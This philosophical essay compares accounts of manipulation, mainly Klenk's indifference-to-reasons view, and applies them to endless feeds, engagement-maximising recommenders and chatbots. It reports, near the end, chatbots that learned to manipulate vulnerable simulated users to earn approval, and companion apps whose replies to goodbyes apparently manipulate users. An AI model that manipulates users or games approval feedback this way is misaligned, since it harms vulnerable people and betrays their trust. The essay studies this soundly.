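Perhaps secrecy matters only because people can't reason about what they don't notice. If so, it would be simpler to define manipulation by its effect on reasoning. The clearest example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message flashes by too fast to see and makes the audience go out and buy a drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such techniques are almost certainly far less effective than this.

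A definition that requires manipulation to bypass reason that completely is too strict, because it would exclude all of Irving's tactics. Tonya, for example, weighs his sulking before she decides.

A looser version counts any influence that works by something other than giving reasons. Suppose a surgeon who wants a patient to have an operation says that 90 per cent of patients survive it, rather than that 10 per cent die. The two statements contain the same information, so a patient who would accept the operation after one and refuse it after the other isn't responding to a reason. This may well be manipulation. But the looser version also covers showing someone who already knows the risks of smoking a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs, and wearing a clean shirt to a job interview. One smart outfit is poor evidence of what a person is usually like, yet it would be odd to say that every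 well-dressed candidate manipulates the interviewer.

One could count fitting emotions as part of reason, so that appealing to the fear of lung disease would no longer count as bypassing it. But deciding which emotions are fitting would require answering most of the original question of what distinguishes manipulation from other kinds of influence.

A third version comes from the philosopher Massimo Renzo, who argues that manipulators exploit our ability to respond to reasons to make us respond badly, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Iago's plot in *Othello* fits this description well. He plants a handkerchief and relies on Othello to infer from it that his wife is unfaithful.

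It is less clear which reasons count. Suppose a man's friends exaggerate the danger of a mole to frighten him into seeing a doctor, and the mole turns out to be cancerous. Given the facts, he had most reason to go, but he went out of a fear that his evidence didn't support. Renzo's second clause may cover this case. Other versions depend only on whether a person does what she has reason to do, so they need to specify whether the facts or her evidence determine those reasons.

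The hardest case comes from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician who doesn't care about the environment learns that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins the election. Gorin thinks she manipulates the voters because she uses them purely as instruments, even though they reasoned correctly from good arguments to a true conclusion. Not everyone will share his intuition, especially if she keeps her promises. Those who do will have to look for the fault in the politician, as Klenk does with his idea of careless influence, rather than in the voters' reasoning.

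### Cookies at the open house

Noggle's 1996 account sets ideals for three things a manipulator can adjust: beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should draw her attention to what matters in the situation. A manipulative action is an attempt to make someone fall short of these ideals, as the influencer understands them.

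On this account, the method can therefore be highly emotional without being manipulative. Noggle uses the term "non-rational counselling" for cases such as describing starving children in vivid detail so that someone gives their suffering the weight you think it deserves. Mike manipulates his daughter Janice when he makes her feel guiltier about a holiday than he knows it deserves. He wouldn't be manipulating her if she had stolen money from her employer and he spent the weekend telling her to return it. She might feel just as guilty, but he would think the guilt appropriate.

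Barnhill tests accounts like this with the example of a house sale. The owner bakes cookies before an open house, knowing that the smell will make visitors more inclined to make an offer. Barnhill calls this manipulation. But a baker who puts fresh cookies by an open window isn't manipulating anyone, even though the baker also knows that the smell will bring in passers-by.

The other accounts have trouble distinguishing the smell of cookies baked to sell a house from the smell outside a bakery. Neither smell is hidden. A visitor who once baked cookies to sell her own house may recognise the trick and still feel at home, while the couple behind her suspect nothing. If only hidden influence counts as manipulation, the owner may have manipulated the couple but not her, although the smell worked on all three. The owner also doesn't give anyone a bad argument or pressure them. And if the smell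 bypasses reason in the house, it presumably does so outside the bakery too.

The smell of cookies is a good reason to buy cookies but a bad reason to buy a house, partly because the smell won't last. Visitors who want a house because of the smell therefore fall short of an ideal for desire, unlike the bakery's customers.

This verdict depends on the ideal behind it. Suppose the owner sincerely believes that people should buy the house that feels most like home, however the feeling came about. By his own standards he has helped his visitors choose well, so on Noggle's 1996 account he hasn't acted manipulatively. Other philosophers would judge him by what actually makes a good reason. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage isn't consistent on this point.

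Barnhill also thinks that Noggle's account covers too much, and her draft revises it case by case. If Mike secretly gives Janice ecstasy to make her more agreeable, her emotions fall far short of ideal, but drugging someone isn't manipulation. So Barnhill requires the influence on beliefs, desires or emotions to be direct, though she admits that she can't yet say exactly what "direct" means. She excludes plain lying by stipulation, while Noggle counts it as manipulation.

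Barnhill's most interesting revision concerns self-interest. Suppose an adviser truthfully tells a president that an unjust war will get him re-elected. If the president agrees to the war, he is being appallingly selfish, and the adviser knows it. Yet the adviser seems to have given him information and advice, whereas an adviser who flatters the president's image of himself as a tough guy does seem manipulative. Barnhill concludes that manipulation makes people fall short in ways that typically aren't in their interest, or probably aren't on this occasion. The word "typically" allows her account to include a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine. The medicine is good for him, but giving in to flirtation usually isn't a sound way to make medical decisions.

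The draft requires the influence to be intentional and measures the shortfall by the manipulator's own ideals. The definition she published in 2014, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, includes neither condition. That makes it easier to apply to software, which may have no intentions or ideals.

### Pressure short of coercion

Irving's threat to sulk is a problem for the idea of falling short. If Tonya values his friendship more than she values doing Y, giving in is sensible. Her belief that he will sulk is true, and her regret at the prospect is fitting. Irving has changed what she has reason to do, and he relies on her to notice the change.

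Barnhill's definition of manipulation leaves out cases where someone manipulates a situation. In her example, one parent wants to go camping and the other doesn't. During the discussion, the first parent calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer, which gives the second parent a good reason to go that didn't exist before. Barnhill agrees that this is manipulation, but she classes it as manipulation of the situation and tells readers to set it aside.

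Some philosophers describe one kind of manipulation as pressure too weak to be coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a doctor who makes it clear she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with her. She hasn't coerced him, because refusing would have been awkward and difficult but not overwhelmingly so. She hasn't persuaded him either. This suggests a scale from persuasion to coercion, with manipulation in the middle.

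The owner who bakes cookies doesn't fit on the scale from persuasion to coercion, since a visitor who walks out loses nothing. Iago doesn't fit on it either. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure claim only that some manipulation works by pressure, and even that may go too far. At a clearance sale, a stranger grabs the same coat as you, glares, and says you'll be sorry if you don't let go. You don't believe he would hurt you, but you let go. He has pressured you without coercing you, which Barnhill calls intimidation. In her view, a manipulator changes someone's will, while a bully overpowers it. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024), which introduces a series of short essays, also describes the scale as inadequate.

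One compromise defines manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow proposed something similar in 1978, defining it as deception or playing on a person's supposed weakness. Either-or definitions can cover nearly every case, but they don't explain why people use one word for such different things.

Noggle's most recent answer, the Mistake Account (2025), is that trickery and pressure both involve a mistake. Trickery leads a person into a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind. Pressure works when and because the person acts akratically, meaning against their own better judgement. A parent makes this second kind of mistake if he still thinks the phone is a bad idea but buys it because he can't stand another evening of nagging.

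Critics doubt that pressure always works through weakness of will. Suppose buying the phone is worth −3 to the parent and another month of nagging is worth −2. If he buys the phone, he has chosen the worse option, so on this account the teenager has manipulated him. Now suppose the teenager nags twice as hard, and the month is worth −4. Buying the phone is now the better option, so the parent makes no mistake by giving in and the account finds no manipulation, although the teenager has behaved worse. Noggle could say that the harder nagging is coercion, but then fairly mild pressure will count as coercion whenever the target loses little by giving in.

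### An endless feed at eleven at night

These accounts differ widely on an invented digital case. At eleven at night, the baker opens a social media feed to look at a friend's photographs, which should take five minutes. The feed has no last page, because new posts load whenever she gets near the bottom. She meant to go to sleep, but she doesn't put the phone down until 11:50. The company used to show twenty posts at a time with a button for more, but it dropped the button after an A/B test in which people stayed longer without it. Nothing in the feed is false, and she can close it whenever she likes.

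The feed's influence is probably not hidden. She can see that the feed doesn't end, though she may not think about the missing button, since Susser and his co-authors point out that people stop noticing technology they use every day. But their definition also requires that she couldn't easily become aware of the influence if she tried, and a minute's thought would probably be enough. The influence would be hidden if the system held back her friend's photographs until it detected that she was about to leave, because she couldn't discover that by studying the screen.

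The feed comes closer to bypassing the baker's reason than Irving's tactics do to bypassing Tonya's. Irving's sulking works only if Tonya thinks about it, whereas the feed keeps the baker longest if she doesn't think at all. The company removed the old button, which had given her a moment to decide whether to go on. But she can still stop and think at any point. A gripping novel without chapter breaks would keep her up just as late, and nobody would say that the novelist had bypassed her reason.

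By half past eleven she believes that she ought to sleep but wants to see one more post. Her desire conflicts with her judgement, so she falls short of one of Noggle's ideals, in a way that usually isn't good for her. On Barnhill's published definition, this is manipulation if the feed's influence is direct enough. On Noggle's 1996 account, it depends on the designers. Removing the button was manipulative if they knew that people would stay up against their better judgement and wanted them to, but not if they took longer visits as a sign that people were enjoying themselves. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer for this sort of reason.

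Nobody is pressing the user to stay, and she loses nothing by closing the feed. A warning that she was about to lose a 200-day streak would put a little pressure on her if she cared about the streak.

In another case, she is on a long train journey with nothing else she would rather do. She scrolls the same feed for the same fifty minutes and is glad of the distraction.

| Proposed condition | In bed at eleven | On the train |
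|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities | Probably not met, unless the system secretly times its posts to keep her | The same |
| Bypassing reason | Partly met, because nothing prompts her to decide | The same |
| Falling short of ideals (Barnhill, 2014) | Met, if the influence is direct enough | Not met |
| Attempt to make her fall short (Noggle, 1996) | Met only if the designers aimed at it | The same |
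| Mistake (Noggle, 2025) | Met, if the feed leads her to stay against her own judgement | Not met |
| Pressure short of coercion | Not met | Not met |

Designers can't excuse manipulation by saying that some influence on users is unavoidable. They might object that a feed must either end or not end, just as every list must have some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers such arguments with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

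### Outcome or process

Jongepier and Klenk distinguish outcome-based from process-based accounts of manipulation. Outcome-based accounts concern the influence's effects on a person, for example whether it has harmed her interests or reduced her autonomy (her ability to govern her own conduct). Process-based accounts concern how the influence works, for example whether it is hidden or bypasses reason.

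The feed influenced the baker by the same process on both evenings, in bed and on the train, so under a purely process-based account either both count as manipulation or neither does. Under an account based on harm, only the evening in bed counts, because she lost nearly an hour of sleep to the feed.

Jongepier and Klenk doubt that outcomes alone can define manipulation. A person can lose an hour to manipulation, but also to a noisy party next door or a burglar. Coercion also tends to leave people worse off and less free, so those outcomes can't distinguish it from manipulation. Some manipulation does no harm, as when a nudge that people don't notice gets them to eat better. Manipulation can even support a person's autonomy. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a guilt trip to keep her to her decision. Whether or not he is wrong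 to do so, he has manipulated her into doing what she had chosen.

An outcome-based account can describe manipulated actions, but it doesn't cover a salesman's failed attempt to manipulate a customer, because the attempt had no effect on the customer. A process-based account can cover the attempt, but it is little help in determining whether anyone was worse off as a result.

Noggle's and Barnhill's accounts don't fit neatly on either side. Both refer to a result, such as excessive guilt, but the influence is manipulation because that result violates a standard for beliefs, desires or emotions. Jongepier and Klenk put these accounts in a third family, based on norms, along with Klenk's own. Klenk's norm, however, applies to the influencer's conduct, not to the state of the person being influenced.

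### Does anyone need a definition?

There may be no single thing to define. The philosopher Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that many features are related to manipulation, including deceptiveness, pressure and playing on irrational impulses, but that none is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen developed a similar view in a 2025 book, arguing that cases count as manipulation by resembling clear examples of it, with no sharp boundary. Barnhill was already tempted by this approach in her draft, where she promised to fall back on Ackerman's view once her audience had produced seventeen counterexamples to her own.

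By 2022 she had a more practical doubt, arguing that for many purposes philosophers would do better to find the particular feature that makes people call an influence manipulative, and then ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. For the baker's feed, this means asking separately about the missing button, the decision to judge the design by time spent, and any secret timing of her friend's photographs. Someone could reasonably object to the timing and accept the missing button without deciding whether either counts as manipulation.

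The usual argument for a precise definition is that lawmakers need one. Cardiff University notes that European Union legislators are intent on regulating manipulative influence, which raises the question of how to identify it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum offered their definition partly so that policymakers could recognise manipulative practices. If a law forbids manipulation, a company has to know whether removing a button would break that law, and two auditors who inspect the same feed should reach the same answer.

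That is a good reason for a law to define what it forbids, but a weaker reason to think that philosophers must first agree on what manipulation is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture the ordinary concept, yet he still proposes a legal right against manipulation. He thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose if it picks out the kinds that governments ought to regulate. A law could also name the objectionable features individually, much as Barnhill recommends, without using the word "manipulation".

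Such a law would probably focus on features that an inspector can find in the software, such as a rule that holds back a friend's photographs until a user is about to leave, or a charge for cancelling. An inspector would find it harder to check whether the baker fell short of an ideal, because that depends on what she had planned to do with her evening.

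## Is manipulation influence that disregards a person's reasons?

Gorin's politician gave voters good arguments only because she expected the arguments to win her the election. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, shares the sense that someone like her manipulates people, and he attributes the manipulation to how she chose her method. She would have used anything that got votes, so she didn't care whether her speeches showed voters any reason to support her.

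### Careless influence

Klenk first set out this view in the 2020 chapter that applies Burr and colleagues' model to manipulation. He gives two conditions for aiming to manipulate someone:

- The manipulator aims to get the other person to behave in a certain way through some method.
- The manipulator disregards whether the method reveals to that person whatever reasons there may be for behaving that way.

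The first condition excludes unintended influence. A very tall man may intimidate the other passengers on a bus, but he isn't manipulating them unless he is trying to get them to do something. A method can be almost anything, including silence, since ignoring someone's call may be a way of getting them to come over.

Klenk calls this careless influence, meaning that the manipulator makes no effort to reveal reasons. A con artist who plans a fraud for months can still be careless in this sense. The manipulator's method may happen to reveal some reasons, but he would have used it even if it revealed none. Klenk compares the manipulator to someone who doesn't care what people think of him and so makes no effort to shape his reputation, though he may happen to have a good one.

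A persuader also wants to change what someone does, but she wants that person to see that the change is reasonable. If she tells a friend to stop smoking because experts agree that it causes cancer, she is trying to give him a reason. She hasn't acted manipulatively, even if he doesn't listen.

The idea resembles the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. A liar wants people to believe something false, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Klenk extends this account from speech to every kind of influence, and replaces indifference to truth with indifference to a person's reasons.

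### Detergent, school lunches and chocolate

Klenk illustrates his account with three cases. In Advertising, a manager wants to sell more of a household detergent, so he makes video clips that convey that it cleans much better than its rivals. He has no evidence for this, but he doesn't care, because he doesn't intend the clips to give anyone evidence. In Nudging, a school board wants pupils to eat better, so it rearranges the cafeteria display to favour healthy food. In Children, Daniel won't go to bed, so his mother promises him chocolate the next day if he goes now.

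Klenk counts all three as manipulative. The detergent's buyers probably have no good reason to prefer it, but the pupils have reasons to eat well and Daniel has reasons to sleep, so the verdict doesn't depend on whether such reasons exist. The school board and Daniel's mother may care about those reasons, but they chose methods that work without showing anyone the reasons.

The school case shows where Klenk disagrees with Noggle and Barnhill, who look for ways manipulation makes people fall short of an ideal. Nudges often bring people closer to an ideal, but Klenk thinks many people still find them manipulative, and that accounts like Noggle's can't explain why.

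Daniel's case is harder to accept as manipulation. His mother's promise works because he understands that going to bed will get him chocolate, so she does care whether he sees that reason. Burr and colleagues would class the promise as trading, which Klenk himself considers less manipulative than nudging. Klenk could answer that Daniel's mother created the chocolate reason, whereas his second condition concerns the reasons Daniel already had, such as needing sleep. But then a shop that offers a discount also manipulates its customers unless it tries to show them why they need the product.

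### From "careless" to "indifferent"

Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2021), which argues that manipulation needn't be hidden, extends the first condition from behaviour to anything a person might do, think or feel. It also replaces "only if" with "if and only if", so meeting both conditions is now enough to count as aiming to manipulate.

The paper treats manipulation as a broad category that may include coercion, which would differ from other manipulation by involving further elements such as force. Whether coercion is a kind of manipulation also depends on which reasons count. A robber who says "your money or your life" reveals an excellent reason to hand over the money, and his threat would fail if the victim didn't see that reason. He acts manipulatively only if reasons he created himself don't count.

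Klenk also compares his account with Sunstein's, on which an influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He objects that people often have good reason to think or feel something without reflecting on it. Someone on a cliff path may rightly feel afraid before she has thought about the drop. A guide who points to the edge to make her afraid isn't manipulating her, because the guide wants her to respond to a real danger.

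The view's name has changed more than once. In 2020 Klenk wrote that carelessness didn't mean negligence, but his chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) describes manipulation as a kind of negligence about revealing reasons. He now prefers "indifference", because "careless" kept suggesting a lazy person rather than a schemer.

The 2022 chapter adds an account of manipulated action, which the two conditions don't cover. Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still complain about how Iago had produced it. The injustice can be minor, as in some flirting, so a person can be manipulated without much cause for complaint.

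Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, makes a larger change by letting a method's function replace the manipulator's intention. A "watch next" suggestion has the function of keeping someone watching, and it counts as manipulative if revealing reasons isn't part of its function. This helps with cases where nobody intends to trick anyone. For example, some A/B testing tools automatically install whichever version of a page performs best, so a shop owner may end up with one that misleads customers. Klenk's account covers this case because the owner didn't care how the page got its results, while Noggle's misses it because it requires an attempt to lead someone astray.

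The endless feed also counts as manipulative on Klenk's account, because the designers didn't remove the button to show anyone a reason for staying. This holds whether the baker is in bed or on the train, and whatever the designers thought about longer visits.

### The argument about software agents

Klenk's argument that some software manipulates its users has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If intelligent software agents attempt directed and careless influence on users, they manipulate them.
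2. Some intelligent software agents attempt such influence.
3. So some intelligent software agents manipulate their users.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Klenk derives the first premise from his definition and gives two arguments for the second. One is empirical and concerns what companies build their software to do. The other is a priori, so it rests on what such software is and doesn't require studying any particular company.

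The first premise requires the two conditions to be sufficient for manipulation, but the 2020 definition makes them only necessary, since someone aims to manipulate "only if" they hold. Klenk then writes that an agent acts manipulatively "whenever" it meets the criteria, which makes them sufficient, and the 2021 paper includes this in the definition.

Rewording the definition doesn't show that it is true. In 2020, Klenk claimed only that his account reveals "some crucial elements" of manipulation, which an account can do without being complete. Suppose a pedestrian is about to step in front of a car and a stranger shouts at her. He wants her to jump back, and he would have shouted a nonsense word if he thought it would work better. He meets both conditions, because he is trying to change her behaviour and doesn't care whether his shout shows her the reason to move, but few people would say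 that he manipulated her.

Klenk can accept the verdict and add that this is harmless manipulation. But he supports his definition partly by showing that it matches what people would say about cases such as the detergent advert. If people's judgements are evidence in those cases, they should also be evidence when they conflict with his definition.

### Does maximising clicks crowd out reasons?

The empirical support begins with the agent's goal. Klenk accepts from Burr and colleagues that some agents aim to maximise engagement, and he thinks the advertising business of companies such as Facebook and Google makes this likely. He also quotes Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, who said that the people building such applications asked how to consume as much of users' time and attention as possible. Klenk admits that most researchers had studied what happened to users, and very few had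 studied the aims of the software or its designers.

This evidence supports the first condition, that the agent is trying to get people to do something. For the second, Klenk argues that the aim of maximising engagement rules out the aim of revealing reasons. He points out that nobody can intend two mutually exclusive things, such as leaving a room and staying in it. But getting clicks and revealing reasons aren't mutually exclusive, because one message can do both.

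Suppose, with invented numbers, that the video site can send the baker one of two notifications. The table shows her chance of opening each.

| Notification | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| "New video: how to rescue dough that hasn't risen" | 12% | 12% |
| A red dot without any text | 15% | 8% |

An agent that maximises openings sends the dot in the first month. By the second month the user has learned to ignore dots, so the agent sends the description, which tells her why she might want to watch. The agent's goal hasn't changed, because U in the expected-utility formula still counts only openings. Reasons affect the formula only by changing P, the chance that she opens the message.

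Klenk is therefore right that such an agent gives no weight to revealing reasons as such. But its designers could forbid any notification that doesn't truthfully describe a video and let the agent maximise openings within that rule. It would then send the description in both months, even though this lowers the opening rate by three percentage points in the first. The agent still maximises engagement among the permitted messages, and part of the explanation for its choice is that the message gives her a reason. So the aim of maximising engagement excludes reasons only if the designers leave them out of both the goal and the rules.

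Klenk discusses a real case of this kind. The nutrition app Cronometer emails new customers to tell them that most people who log at least one activity in their first week keep using the app. He agrees that the email gives them a reason, and that the company may well intend it to. But if the company sends the email only because it is the most reliable way to get people to log something, he thinks its aim is better described as getting them to log something than as giving them a reason.

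### Burr's objection

In a footnote, Klenk reports an objection from Christopher Burr, first author of the 2018 paper. Burr objects that revealing reasons might help an agent earn a user's trust, especially if it trades with her, so the two aims can be compatible. Klenk replies that an agent may reveal reasons as a means but is unlikely to do so as an end in itself, and he concludes that it still acts manipulatively.

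That reply sets a very high standard. A doctor who explains why her patient needs a drug may do so as a means to her ultimate aim, his health. If people avoid manipulation only when they reveal reasons as an end in itself, she has manipulated him. Klenk's later wording is easier to meet, because it requires that the aim of revealing reasons explain the choice of method. The doctor can meet that requirement even though her ultimate aim is his health.

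In his other formulation of the condition, a manipulator would have used the method even if it hadn't revealed any reasons. This leaves open whether the method would still have worked. In the table, "yes" means that the influencer acts manipulatively.

| Influencer | Would use the method if it revealed no reasons but worked just as well | Would use it if it revealed no reasons and lost any effect that depended on them |
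|---|---|---|
| Doctor who wants her patient to understand | No | No |
| Gorin's politician | Yes | No |
| Agent that sends honest descriptions to get clicks | Yes | No |
| Owner who bakes cookies to sell a house | Yes | Yes |

Klenk's account has to use the first question. By that test, the doctor is not manipulative but the politician is, because the politician would willingly use bad arguments if they won as many votes. The first question also answers Burr's objection, since an agent that counts only clicks does not favor an honest description over a dot that gets as many clicks. Under the second question, Burr's objection succeeds, because the agent would drop any description that stopped earning trust.

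The first question is about a situation that may never arise, so it can be hard to answer about a person. It is easier to answer about software if an inspector can read the utility function. A function that counts only clicks gives the same score to two messages that are equally likely to be clicked.

The 2021 paper applies a similar test to the "Mindful Moments" notifications of the meditation app Headspace. It asks whether the designers would still have chosen the notifications if the notifications hadn't revealed reasons for being mindful, and says that they are manipulative if the answer is "no". This seems to be a mistake, because by Klenk's own explanation of manipulation, they are manipulative if the answer is "yes". "Yes" is also the answer one would expect from designers who only wanted engagement.

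An agent may explain itself and still disregard the user's reasons. *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023) argues that revealing the factors behind an algorithm's output can be manipulative, and that indifference explains this better than the exploitation of vulnerabilities does. "Suggested because you watched videos about sourdough" gives the baker some information. But if the site shows it only because people click more often on suggestions with an explanation, the site is as indifferent to her reasons as it was when it sent the dot.

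### Correlations and reasons

Klenk's a priori argument doesn't depend on what companies want. An agent may learn that people aged 25 to 30 are often interested in travel and new experiences, and predict from this that a trip to a new place will excite one of them. Klenk thinks this is knowledge of correlations, which falls short of grasping reasons.

What a person has reason to do can differ from what she wants at the moment. Some philosophers think reasons don't depend on desires at all. Those who do base reasons on desires usually mean desires that would survive reflection, and the baker's clicks at eleven at night don't reliably show which of hers would. Klenk infers that an agent that can't grasp reasons can't aim to reveal them, and he suspects that its interactions with people are "necessarily manipulative". In 2021 he added that most AI systems couldn't even comprehend causes, which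 he considered simpler than the relation between a reason and what it is a reason for.

Even if Klenk's claims about correlations are all true, they may not matter. A navigation app might learn traffic patterns, aim to get drivers onto the fastest road, and tell one of them that an accident has blocked the road ahead. The app grasps reasons no better than the baker's feed does, but it has given the driver an excellent reason to take another road. If failing to grasp reasons counts as disregarding them, the app has manipulated him.

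Any software of this kind would then meet the second condition automatically, so all its directed influence would count as manipulation, even if its designers had carefully made it honest. The account could no longer distinguish a manipulative feed from a helpful app, as it is meant to. Klenk would also have proved more than he intended, since the conclusion of his formal argument is only that some agents manipulate their users.

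He could avoid this by saying that only something that can consider reasons can disregard them. But then an agent that can't grasp reasons can't be careless about them, and the a priori argument supports the opposite conclusion.

The functional version of 2024 offers a better reply. A smoke alarm doesn't understand reasons, but its function is to alert people to smoke, which is a reason to leave the building. If functions can replace intentions in explaining manipulation, they can presumably also replace them in explaining how reasons are revealed, so software can reveal reasons without understanding them. The a priori argument then loses most of its force, and Klenk is left with the empirical question of what a given notification or feed is for.

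### Is the account too broad?

Klenk acknowledged in 2020 that many ordinary ways of influencing people are manipulative on his account, perhaps more than one would expect. He thought this was often correct. If someone could have persuaded a friend just as effectively and safely but manipulated him instead, what she did is at least slightly flawed.

Klenk (2021) considers the objection that a great many economic transactions would be manipulative on this account, because sellers rarely aim to reveal buyers' reasons. Klenk replies that an action can be manipulative without being wrong all things considered, so the account's breadth needn't be a problem.

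This reply protects the definition but weakens the conclusion about software. Under this definition, a feed that manipulates the baker is in the same category as Daniel's mother and most shopkeepers. That may be true, but it gives the baker little reason to worry about the feed in particular.

It also fits poorly with the purpose Klenk gives the concept in his later work. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, he calls manipulation morally dubious and asks how designers can avoid it. He also warns that his criterion might make generative AI necessarily manipulative, which wouldn't help separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. *Rethinking Manipulation*, published the same year, calls this problem a key challenge. A company can't follow an instruction to avoid manipulation if everything it could build would count as manipulative.

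Klenk himself criticizes other accounts as too broad. In a 2021 paper on the safety of language agents, Kenton and colleagues defined manipulation as influence that bypasses rationality, uses trickery or applies pressure, and conceded that this might be too wide-ranging. Klenk objects that such a definition overburdens designers. He also doubts that manipulation can be placed on a scale from persuasion to coercion, partly because this could make dressing up for a job interview count as manipulation. Yet a candidate who wears a suit because it impresses interviewers, and would wear something else if that worked better, seems to meet both of Klenk's own conditions for manipulation.

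A narrower account would count indifference as manipulative only when the influencer could have revealed reasons without much difficulty or harm. That would exclude the stranger who shouts at the pedestrian, and perhaps the mother of a child too young to understand why sleep matters. The feed would still count as manipulative, since a site can easily describe its videos honestly. The job candidate would remain a problem for the account, because he could have relied on his record.

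Klenk suggests working out in more detail what it takes to reveal reasons to someone, and his account depends on this. A photograph of a smoker's lungs might reveal a reason to stop smoking or merely frighten someone into stopping, and whether the person who shows it can be cleared of manipulation depends partly on which it does.

### Chatbots that give reasons

A recommender mostly shows people things, so it plausibly disregards their reasons. But a chatbot can give the baker a reason to act by telling her that her dough hasn't risen because her kitchen is too cold, and that she should move the bowl somewhere warmer. She can then test the advice.

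Klenk doesn't take fluency as evidence of concern for reasons. He compares generative AI to Frankfurt's bullshitter because it can produce plausible text without regard for its truth. But on his account, bullshit is manipulative only if it also meets the first condition. Even a chatbot that understands little about bread may not be trying to influence the baker if it gains nothing from what she does with her dough.

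In early 2024 Klenk thought that chatbots such as ChatGPT couldn't yet adjust their output to any goal besides predicting text, and he expected systems that optimise for influence to come later. This seems to have been out of date already, since his own paper describes how developers had trained a language model on people's rankings of its answers, which gives the model a goal that depends on what people approve of.

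Williams and Carroll's chatbots, which learned to manipulate a vulnerable minority of simulated users, are a harder test for the account. If they behaved properly with everyone else only because this earned a thumbs-up, they were equally indifferent to every user's reasons. On Klenk's account, they then acted manipulatively towards everyone, much as Gorin's politician did while giving good arguments.

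Whether that seems right probably depends on what one wants to know. Someone deciding whether to trust the system would find it useful to learn that it would treat her worse if she became vulnerable. But a count of victims seems wrong if it includes people who asked a question and got an honest answer.

Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what the system produced for a user with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A discrepancy is a sign of manipulation. In the experiment, discrepancies would probably appear only for the vulnerable users, who are the smaller group, so the test covers fewer cases than the definition. It can also raise false alarms, since a chatbot that aims to give good reasons may get them wrong.

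Still, the comparison is practical with chatbots in a way it isn't with people. An inspector could ask a shop's chatbot a customer's question, then ask the same model the same question with an instruction to set out the reasons for and against buying. Together, the two replies could show that the shop's version left out every reason against buying, which neither reply would show alone.

Klenk doubts that anyone can identify manipulation from the words alone. "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint. If he is right, the researchers who classified companion apps' replies to users' goodbyes found likely signs of manipulation, but to establish it they would also have to know why the apps gave those replies. An app's profit from longer conversations is relevant evidence, but it doesn't show why the app gave a particular reply.

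Chatbots also make the a priori argument harder to defend. If they grasp reasons, the argument doesn't apply to them. If they don't, the argument depends on whether an agent must grasp reasons in order to reveal them. If it must, the advice about the cold kitchen revealed no reasons, even though the baker used it to rescue her dough. If it needn't, software can reveal reasons after all. The argument was most convincing when the typical software agent could rank items but couldn't say anything about them.

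Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that chatbots invite users to experience their output as if it came from an agent with intentions or understanding, even when users know better. This matters for reason-giving, since people often accept a reason partly because of who offers it. The baker may follow a chatbot's advice because it sounds like it came from someone who has thought about her problem.

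The same chapter notes that influence for someone's own good, such as getting her to eat better, can still use manipulative means. Klenk asks whether a system that merely simulates understanding could ever permissibly influence people in this way, and leaves the question open. His earlier argument doesn't settle the question, because he held then that manipulation isn't always wrong. Until November 2025, he led a research project that asked whether relationships with AI can create ethical obligations (described on LMU Munich's page *A Relational Ethics of Manipulation*). If they can, the maker of a companion app might owe its users more candour than a billboard's owner owes passing drivers.

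In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should face stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to each other. Klenk, by contrast, tests a politician and a chatbot by the same two conditions, so he must judge them alike if they give the same argument with the same indifference. On Tarsney's approach, the chatbot's argument could be unacceptable even if the politician's was acceptable.

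## Can software manipulate people without having intentions?

Most accounts of manipulation, including Klenk's original conditions, Noggle's 1996 account and the definition in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, require a manipulator who intends or attempts something. It is disputed whether a recommender system does either. If it doesn't, either software can't manipulate people or these definitions are too narrow.

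An invented case helps to compare the possible answers. A company trains a feed to maximise the minutes people spend on it. The feed learns that upsetting posts shorten visits at midday but lengthen them after eleven at night, perhaps because tired people keep reading in search of reassurance.

| Post at the top of the feed | Expected visit at midday | Expected visit after eleven at night |
|---|---|---|
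| Cheerful | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Upsetting | 8 minutes | 25 minutes |

Several nights a week, the baker opens the feed at 11:00 and finds stories about kitchen fires and contaminated flour. She reads until 11:50 and goes to bed anxious. No engineer wrote a rule about upsetting posts, and nobody at the company has noticed the pattern.

### The people behind the feed

Perhaps only people manipulate, and the feed is their tool. Saying that an app manipulates its users would then be a loose way of saying that the company that made it does. Sean Parker's remark about consuming users' time and attention supports this view because it describes what Facebook's builders wanted.

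But the feed's designers wanted the baker's attention, which isn't the same as wanting to frighten her, and they didn't know that the feed would frighten her. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post by the philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson, describes a similar case. An Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to suggest videos and adverts that will interest people. It shows far-right videos that urge insurrection, along with adverts for guns. Some viewers sympathise with the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer only expected people to see things they were already interested in, so the engineer doesn't seem to have been trying to manipulate them.

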